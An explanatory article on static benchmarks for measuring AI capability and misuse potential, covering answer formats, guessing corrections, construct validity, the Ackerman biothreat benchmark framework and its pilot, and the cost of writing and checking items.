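# Static benchmarks for measuring AI capability: comparability, cost and limits in assessing misuse

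## What a static benchmark is and why evaluators use one

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers, that evaluators give to one AI model after another. The models are mostly large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The result is usually a single percentage, which developers use to compare each new model with earlier ones. Since about 2024, developers and governments have also used static benchmarks to help judge whether a model could assist someone who intends serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

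A static benchmark has three fixed parts. The *items* are the individual questions or tasks. The *answer key* lists the answers that count as correct. The *marking rule* sets how to compare a response with the key and how many points to award. Changing any of them makes a different test, even if the name stays the same.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry association of large AI developers, uses a slightly wider definition. It defines a benchmark evaluation as one that quantifies a model's capabilities against standardised criteria, so that people can compare results at scale, over time and across models. The evaluation should be replicable and is typically automatic, though some benchmarks need human markers. The definition does not require the questions to stay fixed, so a test with new questions every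 month could qualify as a benchmark without being static.

Suppose an evaluator is testing school astronomy and one item reads: "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mars (C) Mercury (D) Earth". The answer key lists C. The harness, which is the software that presents items to a model and collects its answers, sends the question with an instruction to finish on a single letter. The model writes two sentences about orbits and ends with "C". The harness extracts the letter, compares it with the key and records a 1. It would record a 0 for any other letter or for a reply with no readable letter. Only the letter is scored, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a well-reasoned correct answer. The harness repeats this process for the remaining items. A model that gets 140 of 200 items right scores 70%, and the next model is tested on the same 200 items.

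### Answer formats

The astronomy item is multiple choice, which is the easiest format to mark because a few lines of code can do it and no two markers will disagree. The drawback is that the options can give away the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test with four options per question, where blind guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a successor with ten options, it reached 41%, where guessing gives 10%. A language model had written many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and this seems to have made the right answer easier to spot, although the extra options were meant to make guessing harder. These figures measure how well a model can be trained to find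 the answer from the options alone, not whether an ordinary model does this when it can also see the question. The same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro before its special training.

The second format asks for a short exact answer, such as a number, a formula or a name. There are no options to exploit, lucky guesses are rare, and marking can still be automatic. But the format only suits questions with one short, indisputable answer, and simple software is bad at recognising a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and ran a public ranking of them, found in February 2025 that its software had rejected correct answers to hard maths problems because of their formatting. After the company fixed the marking, the average score on those problems rose by 4.66 percentage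 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, although neither the models nor the questions had changed.

One remedy is to have a second language model compare the answers. It is given the question, the response and the official answer, and checks only whether the two answers mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues, who call this answer matching, tested it on maths problems where a rule-based program could supply the true marks. They measured agreement with those marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A very small matching model scored 0.97. The multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems the tested model could not solve when it had to write out the answer. Providing the official answer improved marking far more than using a larger model did. A model several hundred times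 larger than the small matcher scored 0.72 without the official answer and 0.98 with it.

Converting an old benchmark this way shrinks it, because many multiple-choice questions only make sense with their options attached. When Chandak and colleagues filtered those questions out of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a set of very hard science questions), they lost more than half the items. They did not test what happens when a model exploits the matcher by giving several answers at once.

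Some questions have no short answer, such as those that ask for an explanation, a plan or a diagnosis of a failed experiment. These need the third format, in which an answer is marked against a rubric, a list of things a good response should contain. *FrontierScience* (2026) includes both short-answer and rubric-marked problems. Its olympiad-style problems end in a number, an expression or a short phrase. Its research problems each have a ten-point rubric that gives credit for intermediate steps. A language model does the marking there too, and a response passes with seven points or more.

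The choice of marker had almost no effect on marks in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), which collected 3,456 marks on 24 open-ended exam questions from cheap and expensive models. The answer being marked explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and the choice of marker explained 0.2%. Removing the detailed criteria from the rubrics while keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut the markers' reliability from 0.888 to 0.628 and inflated the marks. This fits the maths result above, but 24 exam questions with official answers are an easy case. Where experts disagree about the right answer, there may be nothing as reliable to put in the rubric.

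How much does the choice of format matter for the verdict on a given item? Quite a lot, on the evidence of *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings. Five commercial models faced the same items in both formats. About 39% of the open answers were partly right, which leaves these clear-cut cases:

| Result for one model on one item | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
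| Right in both formats | 21% |
| Wrong in both formats | 15% |
| Right only in multiple choice | 19% |
| Right only in the open format | 6% |

The formats gave different results in about four in ten of the clear-cut cases, and usually the model was right only in multiple choice. The opposite also happens. On one summary question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

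The open formats seem closer to real misuse, since a person who asks a model for help doesn't give it four options that include the right answer. Evaluators still use multiple choice because it is inexpensive and many earlier models already have scores.

### Correcting for guessing

On four-option questions a model with no relevant knowledge at all will score about 25%. The usual correction rests on a simple picture in which the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, it gets those right plus a quarter of the rest:

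score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25

Solving for *k* gives the corrected score:

*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

The astronomy model that scored 70% therefore has a corrected score of 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. Counting items gives the same result. A model that could answer 120 of the 200 questions without guessing, and guessed on the other 80, would get about 20 of those right by chance, for a total of 140, or 70%. A raw score of 25% is corrected to zero, a raw score of 100% stays the same, and a raw score below 25% becomes negative.

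With a different number of options, the same reasoning gives (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *c* is the chance of a lucky guess. The correction matters most when a benchmark mixes question types. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, gives the example of a 50% score, which shows some ability if chance is one quarter but none if chance is one half. *MuseBench* (2026), on audiovisual art, applies the correction item by item because the number of options varies. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes the same subtraction, with a rescaling to 0–100, for its public ranking. If every item has four options and every model answers every item, the correction changes the models' scores but not their order, so comparing published figures requires knowing whether each is raw or corrected.

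The formula also assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible", though he argued that a different assumption could justify the same kind of scoring. The main problem is partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but never knows which of the other two is right, will score 50% raw and 33% corrected. The correction also fails to remove all of the score a model can gain from options that give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues got 39% on MMLU without the questions, which is still about 19% after correction.

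### Why evaluators use them

Evaluators use static benchmarks partly because every model takes the same test. When two models get the same items and marking, a difference in their scores has fewer possible causes than it would if a different expert had questioned each one. Another laboratory can also check the result by rerunning the test with the same items, answer key, harness and settings and seeing whether it gets about the same score.

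Static benchmarks also spread their cost over many models. The developer pays people to write and check the items once, then each run adds only the cost of marking and of the text the model reads and writes. If a benchmark cost $50,000 to build and $100 per run, the first result would cost $50,100, but the average over fifty models would be $1,100, and the fifty-first would add another $100. An organisation that uses somebody else's public benchmark pays only for the runs. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, suggests that such tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. NIST also used results from 22 leading models on three common benchmarks to demonstrate a new statistical method for AI scores. It is hard to imagine having that many results to draw on with any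 of the methods that follow.

### The dearer methods

*Misuse potential* is how much a model could help a person who intends serious harm. *Uplift* is the improvement in what a person can do with a model over what they can do with other tools, such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly define harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. A static benchmark doesn't measure uplift directly, because it tests the model without a user.

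In red teaming, people probe a model in open-ended ways to try to get harmful help or behaviour out of it. They adapt to what the model does, and can find problems nobody thought to write a benchmark item about. Red teaming takes skilled people's time, and two red teams may well try different things, which makes their findings hard to compare across models.

An uplift study is an experiment in which one group of people gets the model, a control group gets only other resources, typically web search, and both attempt the same tasks. The difference between the groups' results estimates the uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that AI safety research should focus on these studies and that it relies too heavily on benchmarks and red teaming. Their case for the relevance of uplift studies is strong, but the studies are slower to run because each new model requires new participants.

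In agent tasks, the model works as an AI agent: it runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a code runner, and chooses its own next step to carry out the task itself. Evaluators have to build a sealed-off computing environment for it, and each attempt can take far longer than one exam answer. A set of agent tasks is also a static benchmark if the tasks and marking stay fixed, and a companion brief on biology from the Frontier Model Forum classifies agent tests as benchmarks.

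A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends baselines because without one nobody can tell whether 10% is a strong or a poor result. People sometimes confuse a baseline with uplift, but the people in a baseline take the test without the model's help. If a model beats their score, that shows it can answer the questions, but not how much better they would do with its help.

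### From school subjects to hazardous knowledge

*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) begins its history of benchmarks in 2018 with GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Models soon passed the human score on GLUE, and researchers replaced it with a harder set, SuperGLUE. MMLU followed in 2020 with nearly 16,000 questions across 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law. When MMLU was released, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, or about 25% after correction for guessing. MMLU's creators estimated that experts would score about 90%, and by mid-2024 several models scored 88%. Harder tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam took over much of MMLU's role.

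Question sets on hazardous knowledge, such as WMDP, became prominent in 2024, and developers' safety reports moved towards benchmarks at about the same time. The Frontier Model Forum's biology brief lists public documents on biological risk and the methods each used. It lists only red teaming for OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. For the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o1, it lists benchmarks, along with red teaming or a controlled study for all but Gemini's. By then, government institutes in the UK and the US were also running benchmarks, including in a joint test of o1 before its release.

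People use benchmark scores for different purposes. A developer may test a model before adding safeguards, to find out how strong the safeguards need to be. Government evaluators want to check a developer's claims or find out whether a model poses a risk of misuse. Researchers look for the places where models still fail. NIST also includes procurement specialists and business decision-makers in the audience, and they mostly need to know whether a product will do a particular job. A score on general science questions might be useful to a researcher but of little use to a government evaluator. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark, because the purpose affects which test to use, how to score it and how to report the result.

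## Deciding what the questions should measure

Once evaluators know why they are testing, they have to turn that purpose into questions. This takes five steps: naming the decision the result will inform, defining the ability they want to measure, breaking it into parts, choosing between direct and proxy questions, and writing down what the benchmark leaves out. A skipped step rarely shows in the score, because the harness computes a percentage whether or not the questions are relevant to the decision.

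### From a decision to a construct

It is more useful to design a test around a specific decision, such as whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release, than around a broad purpose such as "assess biological risk". The developer can then ask what the model would have to be able to do, and for whom, to need those safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives example wording for a hypothetical developer worried about a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 to spend. The developer assumes that laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so a model that gave them expert advice on technique in an accessible form would be a concern. The developer would therefore test the model on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A developer worried about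 a state weapons programme would need a different test, because a state can already employ people with those skills.

The *construct* is the ability or knowledge that a benchmark's builders want to measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the construct. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends defining the construct precisely and operationally, so that a stranger could work out from the definition what to observe. "Knows biology" is too vague, but "can find the mistake in a written account of a failed laboratory procedure" is specific enough. Under that definition, a high score supports only the claim that the model can find mistakes on paper, in procedures like those in the test.

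A definition also separates constructs that share a subject, such as refusal and capability in biology. *BioTIER* (2026) measures refusal. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 biology prompts, and a model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144. A model that knows a lot of dangerous biology but declines to discuss it would do well on the 398 prompts, while a model that knows none of it but tries to answer everything would do badly. Their order could easily reverse on a capability test. Evaluators need the capability score to decide whether a model needs safeguards and the refusal score to check whether those safeguards work.

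Most constructs have parts. GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems, requires reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic. A model that gets an item wrong may have misread the story or multiplied wrongly, and the total score doesn't show which. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) suggest taking arithmetic out of the score by letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, which the marking software works out. They also suggest rating how much reading and how much reasoning each problem demands. The International Network similarly recommends measuring the parts separately, or at least ensuring that one part doesn't distort the measurement of another.

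### Direct questions, proxy questions and omissions

A direct question tests the construct itself, meaning what the benchmark is intended to measure. A *proxy question* is a safer question whose correct answer should correlate with knowledge that can't be tested openly. For direct questions, the International Network recommends checking whether the items cover the range of relevant tasks and whether their format resembles real use. If the benchmark is only related to the construct, evaluators also need evidence for that relationship, which they can build from use cases, threat models and expert knowledge. Without this evidence, a proxy score could be high or low for reasons unrelated to the hazard.

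The marking method can also introduce proxies. The International Network warns that deciding to mark by machine can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can mark. Suppose an evaluator wants to test planning but finds plans hard to mark, and so uses multiple-choice questions about plans instead. The construct has then changed from making a plan to recognising a good one, though the benchmark's name has probably stayed the same.

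Writing down what a benchmark omits is the easiest of the five steps. For example, a benchmark on bacteria leaves out viruses, and a written exam leaves out manual skill. A sentence or two on each omission would stop readers from treating a narrow score as a measure of the whole subject.

### What reviews of existing benchmarks found

Most benchmarks lack a widely agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of the 445 with a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522).

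Using a contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. "Harmlessness" has no agreed meaning, and a benchmark builder who picks one at least lets readers see which it is. The other results are harder to excuse. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

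Many benchmark builders also reused old questions, which can carry a hidden bias. AIME, a maths competition that language-model researchers often borrow from, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on AIME would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define the construct, its scope and its parts.
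2. Keep other skills out of the score. A strict answer format, for example, can trip up a model that knows the answer.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks, for instance by random sampling.
4. When reusing old questions, disclose it and report their weaknesses.
5. Prepare for contamination, which is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, by checking for it and holding some items back.
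6. Report the number of items and the uncertainty in the scores.
7. Study the wrong answers, to see whether models fail because they lack the ability in question or for some unrelated reason.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of something that matters.

The percentages are approximate, even though they are reported to decimal places. One main reviewer assessed most papers, and on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those in specialist journals, where a biosecurity test might well appear.

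In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that their builders had defined in advance. Only 34% specified what they left out, and only 38% tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Most (79%) reported a simple pass rate as their main result. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines.

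Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem. A benchmark's builders first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the responses to a number, and the link to real harm can weaken at both stages. Halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm its users experience. A pass rate on a misuse benchmark has the same weakness, because an answer found in any textbook counts as much as one that removes somebody's main obstacle.

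Many of the 210 benchmarks test things like biased output or resistance to manipulation, so the figures may not fully apply to tests of dangerous knowledge. Yu and colleagues treat their exact counts as indicative. No static benchmark can fully answer their complaint about known risks, since a fixed set of questions contains only what somebody thought to ask. Adding the missing list of what a benchmark leaves out would be much easier.

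### Three complaints about biological question sets

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) applies these design steps to one narrow subject, bacterial weapons. It begins with three criticisms of earlier question sets, such as the multiple-choice WMDP.

A total score on questions scattered across several tasks hides whether a model can help with a whole task. Suppose a benchmark has 100 short-answer items, 25 on each of four tasks. Model A answers every item on one task and none of the rest, while Model B answers six or seven items on each task. Both score 25%, but Model A may be able to take a user through one task from beginning to end, whereas Model B can help only with parts of each. Model A's low score could therefore be falsely reassuring.

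A higher score can mislead in the same way. Ackerman and colleagues imagine 100 questions in ten groups, each measuring a different aspect of risk. One model gets four right in every group, for a total of 40. Another gets everything right in five groups and nothing in the other five, for a total of 50. If the five groups it got wrong cover potential damage and uplift, it is far from clear that the second model is more dangerous.

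Helping with one task is much less than helping with a whole attack. One design principle in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for AI agents, is that tasks should match the steps on a path to harm, so that the results together give an estimate for the whole path. If a path had five essential steps and a model succeeded at each 80% of the time, multiplying would give 0.8⁵, or about a 33% chance of completing the path. But multiplying assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, which is doubtful when the same model attempts them all. It also assumes that the user contributes nothing. The results for each step are still useful even if readers don't trust the combined estimate.

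Scattered sets can also contain many items that depend on the same piece of knowledge. Suppose 20 items in another 100-item benchmark depend on one fact. A model that gets those 20 wrong and 40 of the other 80 right scores 40%. If its successor gets the 20 right but does no better on the rest, it scores 60%, which looks like a large advance in dangerous knowledge even though the only gain is one fact. With one item on that fact instead of 20, the benchmark would have 81 items, and the score would have risen from 49.4% (40/81) to 50.6% (41/81).

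The second complaint is that attackers differ in skill. A state programme would start with trained staff and might ask about advanced techniques, while a small extremist cell would ask much more basic questions. Ackerman and colleagues argue that low-skill attackers deserve more attention, because they are more likely to try, have more to gain from a model's help and can still do substantial harm. A benchmark of only very hard questions could miss the help that matters most to them. Basic questions also pose a problem, because a student might ask the same ones.

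The third complaint is that much of an attack isn't biology. An attacker also has to choose a target and avoid discovery, for example, and these choices interact with the technical ones. A model that is weak on the science could still give useful help with the rest, and an exam that covers only biology would not detect that.

### Five levels, from category to prompt

To deal with these complaints, Ackerman and colleagues started from the attack and worked down to the questions. Their framework has five levels, shown here with the opening of a restaurant as a harmless parallel:

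| Level | What it is | Number | Restaurant parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad area of activity | 9 | Setting up the kitchen |
| Element | A part of a category | 27 | Equipment |
| Task | Something a person has to get done | 117 | Choose an oven |
| Query | A question that comes up during the task | 1,361 | What size of oven do 40 diners need? |
| Prompt | The exact words sent to the model | 1,010 | "Recommend an oven size for a 40-seat restaurant and explain your reasoning." |

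Every prompt belongs to a query, every query to a task, and so on upwards. An evaluator can therefore report a score for each task or category, and if the threat changes, the builders need to rewrite only the affected parts.

Ten biosecurity specialists commented on a draft of the top two levels and then listed the tasks. The team wanted tasks that were specific to biological attacks and likely to stay relevant for at least five years. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 queries. At least three people, including at least one specialist, worked on each task. The team included non-specialists to address the second complaint, since they could ask what a less skilled attacker might ask.

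The team then cut the list to 1,361 queries. It removed those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, and merged duplicates, which makes it less likely that 20 items test the same fact. It also took out queries that would apply to any kind of terrorism and saved them for a possible separate benchmark. This makes the set more specific but only partly answers the third complaint, because the score no longer covers a model's general help with planning an attack.

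One category has 279 queries and another has 30, so a plain average over all the queries would give the first more than nine times the weight of the second. The framework gives no reason to think the first is nine times as important. Anyone who wants a single total can either choose the weights deliberately or accept weights set by how many queries happened to be written for each category.

Organising the material this way could give attackers a blueprint, an ordered list of everything they must do, which a scattered question set would not. Ackerman and colleagues therefore restricted the task list to vetted users and withheld details of four of the nine categories.

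In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned queries into prompts. They kept only prompts that a person could not easily answer with ordinary search tools, for instance because the information was not online, because it took hours to collect, or because the search returned a wrong answer. A good response from a model therefore suggests some advantage over web search, but it does not establish that the scores predict real uplift. Developers will need to repeat the filtering as search tools improve.

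### The pilot

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested one open-source model on the 1,010 prompts. They withheld the model's name because it refused only about 8% of them. They had worked to reduce refusals to get more answers to mark, so an ordinary user might see a higher refusal rate.

The prompts named real pathogens of concern, while other benchmarks often substitute safer ones. Ackerman and colleagues argue that the amount and kind of public writing about pathogens of concern differ from those for safer pathogens, so a model's ability with one group may not match its ability with the other. This is a good argument against assuming that safer pathogens are adequate proxies, though the pilot didn't compare models' ability with the two groups. They also argue that naming the pathogens is less risky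 in this benchmark than in others, because it has no answer key to leak.

The team ran several versions of the prompts, combined the results of two, and dropped duplicates, refusals and nonsensical replies. That left 942 responses. Fifteen specialists marked about 200 to 400 responses each, on five scales. The three main ones ran from 0 to 10, with a cautious cut-off at 6 and a more tolerant one at 8:

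| Scale | Average | Share at 6 or above | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard to the public (10 is most dangerous) | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three on the same response | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

On the other two scales, the responses averaged 1.62 out of 5 for novelty and 81 out of 100 for how likely a user would be to accept them. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biological risk, although its low refusal rate worried them.

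The gap between accuracy and completeness is the most useful finding. A conventional answer key mostly checks accuracy, and on that alone this model would have looked alarming. But an accurate response can still leave out most of what a person would need. Fewer than half of the responses reached the cautious cut-off for completeness, and even a score of 6 on that scale means that several steps are missing.

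The team also calculated a combined risk score. Before some adjustments, it appears to be:

score = 5 × hazard + (accuracy × completeness) / 2

This score has a maximum of 100. The published formula multiplies the two halves, but that would allow scores up to 2,500, which doesn't fit the paper's cut-offs of 55 and 70. Adding the halves instead, using the average marks, gives about 34.5, close to the reported average of 32.81. The adjustments raise the score for novelty and lower it for frequent refusals and for answers that a user would probably reject. On this measure, 10.1% of responses passed the cautious cut-off and 1.6% passed the tolerant one, almost the same as in the simpler count.

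The paper's results for another measure, which counts responses that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete, are inconsistent. It puts the cautious figure at 47.6% overall but above 75% in every category.

The pilot gave less support to the five-level structure than to the marking scales. The structure should help evaluators find where the risk is concentrated, but the team saw no drastic differences between categories and recommended general improvements to the model's safeguards. The structure might matter more with another model. A pilot on a single model also can't show whether the benchmark separates safer models from more dangerous ones.

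### Is the realism worth the labour?

Fifteen specialists marking 200 to 400 responses each produce 3,000 to 6,000 sets of marks. At an illustrative five minutes per set and $100 an hour, this would take 250 to 500 hours and cost $25,000 to $50,000. The evaluator has to pay for this marking again with every new model, a recurring cost that static benchmarks are supposed to avoid. Ackerman and colleagues accept that their method is slower than multiple choice, but say that it needs far fewer resources than red teaming.

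Human marking also makes models harder to compare, since next year's specialists may be stricter than this year's. The team discarded any mark that was more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that response. This moved the medians by less than 2%, but in other cases a discarded mark might come from the only specialist who noticed the danger.

Expert labour doesn't guarantee realism either. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody involved had planned or carried out a biological attack, so the experts had to reason from past cases. The framework covers only bacteria and doesn't yet account for models that work as agents or with specialised biological tools. The team recommends using the framework alongside red teaming.

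Most of the cost is in the expert marking, though, and an evaluator can adopt the structure without it. Labelling each item by task, limiting the number of items that rest on one fact, and reporting scores by task would improve an automatically marked benchmark at very little cost. Specialists could then mark a sample of written answers to check whether the accurate ones are also complete enough to be useful. This fits the International Network's advice to check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. Full expert marking makes more sense for the few models for which these cheaper methods leave an important decision in doubt.

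## Writing and checking questions on a small budget

Once its builders have decided what to measure, a benchmark needs items and a correct answer key. There are five common ways of getting items:

| Way of getting items | Main expense | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting existing exam questions | Copying and tidying | Copying errors, answers already online |
| Paying experts to write and validate | Expert hours | Few items for the money |
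| Open call with prizes | Prizes and review | Trick questions, wrong keys |
| Altering published material | Preparing and spot-checking the changes | The planted error is harmless, or isn't the only one |
| Having a model write them | Expert checking | Items that look better than they are |

### Five ways of getting items

Copying existing questions is the cheapest way to build a benchmark, because it avoids the expense of writing them. Students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for professional exams (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). But copying introduces errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found chemistry questions in which part of the question had become option A and the real option D was missing. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.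 Many law questions assume US law without saying so. Since the sources are public, models may also have seen the answers in training.

Paid experts who held or were studying for a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry wrote GPQA's hard multiple-choice questions, each in their own field. A second expert answered each question and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it with unrestricted web access. Pay averaged about $95 an hour, including bonuses. Writers earned more if the other experts got their question right, which encouraged clear questions with correct answer keys, and if the people from other fields got it wrong, which encouraged hard ones.

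The outsiders averaged over half an hour per question and got 34% right. The experts matched the answer key only 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. GPQA-Diamond, the strictest subset, keeps the questions that both experts got right and most outsiders got wrong. It has 198 questions, just over a third of the original 546.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a data company, collected its questions through an open call. The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Each submission was first tested on several leading models. It went on to two rounds of human review if the models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse than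 chance. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and the final public set has 2,500.

The prizes come to only $200 per public question, excluding the cost of reviewers and staff. Contributors were not paid for rejected questions. According to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), one computer scientist wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions, so one person's interests shaped nearly 3% of the exam.

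HLE's weak point was how its questions were reviewed. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and writers had a financial reason to submit anything the models got wrong. The organisers later paid outsiders to report errors, until March 2025. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) describes the clean-up that followed. The company removed the confirmed errors, then looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it. Staff checked these by hand, removed any that were easy to look up, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool.

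Open calls for questions remain popular. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. The contest accompanies a benchmark of simple everyday questions.

Altering published material takes less writing. ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 set of biology research questions called LAB-Bench, starts from published laboratory protocols. The builder changes or removes a step, describes the disappointing result and asks what would fix it. A harmless equivalent could start from a bread recipe that says to dissolve the yeast in water at 35°C. The builder would change 35 to 85, report that the dough did not rise, and offer four possible corrections. The builder knows the answer because they made the error, and software can make many such changes quickly.

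The answer key is reliable only if the planted error is well chosen, though. Changing 35°C to 38°C would make no difference to the bread, so the item would have no sensible answer. The original recipe might also contain a second mistake that explains the result equally well. A model that has memorised the original could identify the altered number without working out why it matters. Someone who knows the subject therefore needs to check a sample of the altered items.

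### Can a model write the questions?

A language model can draft a thousand questions for very little money. The best evidence on their quality comes from having people answer them, and it is mixed. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) compared model-written and human-written reading questions for Portuguese primary pupils, and found them about equally difficult and about equally good at separating stronger pupils from weaker ones.

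In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor asked ChatGPT for a counterpart to each of 32 course questions, without retrying any, and kept the 24 that passed two checks. Students got 83% of the human-written questions right and 74% of ChatGPT's, which were closer to the textbook's wording. The lower score could mean that ChatGPT's questions were harder or that they were less clear.

Questions are much easier to write for school reading and course quizzes than for research science, where builders often ask other models to judge the drafts. For *SPM-Bench* (2026), an automatically written test about a family of high-resolution microscopes, four models rated 200 of the questions from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5's ratings averaged 3.86 and Qwen 3.6 Max's averaged 4.74. The paper is too generous in treating the ratings as strong evidence of near-expert quality, because these two averages differ by almost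 a full point and no human expert has confirmed which is right.

Models may also give higher ratings to questions written in a model's style. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a Gemini model rated about 1,000 questions from the SAT, the US college entrance test, without being told their source. These questions averaged 4.80 out of 5, compared with 4.89 for questions written by Gemini and 4.82 for questions written by GPT. The paper suggests that the model-written questions matched the judge's preferences in style and structure. Model ratings also often differ from human ones. In *STRIVE* (2025), models and human experts rated 200 questions on five qualities, such as grammar and relevance, and gave exactly the same rating between 32% and 74.5% of the time, depending on the quality, the model and the method.

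*ChemExplain* (2026) offers the best support for using models to judge questions. Eight chemistry experts rated 600 questions that a model had accepted. The average rating was 4.53 against a pass mark of 4.0, every question passed, and agreement with the model was 0.919 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the experts saw only accepted questions, so the result doesn't show how many good ones the model rejected. Rating a question's quality is also a weaker test than solving it without seeing the answer key. On this evidence, a small team can reasonably let a model draft questions as long as a person solves each one before it goes into the benchmark.

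### What an accepted item costs

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a team commissions 1,000 drafts. Each takes four expert hours to write and review, at $100 an hour:

1,000 × 4 × $100 = $400,000

If half of the drafts pass review, each accepted item takes eight expert hours and costs $800. If only a quarter pass, the cost doubles to $1,600. Rare specialists would charge more than the $100 an hour assumed here.

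The team spends half of the $400,000 on drafts that nobody will use. If it could identify the 500 bad drafts after one hour each instead of four, it would spend 2,000 hours on the good drafts and 500 on the bad ones. The total cost would fall to $250,000, or $500 per accepted item. So running any cheap automatic check before the expert review saves money.

With $20,000, a team could buy 25 new questions at $800 each, or an hour of checking for each of 200 existing questions. For a small team, repairing a public question set is usually better value than writing a new one, if a suitable set exists and models haven't memorised it.

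### What a wrong answer key does

If 8% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 92%. A model that scores 95% must have matched some of the wrong keys, by luck, by making the same mistake as the key's writer or by memorising the key. Differences between scores above 92% are therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability.

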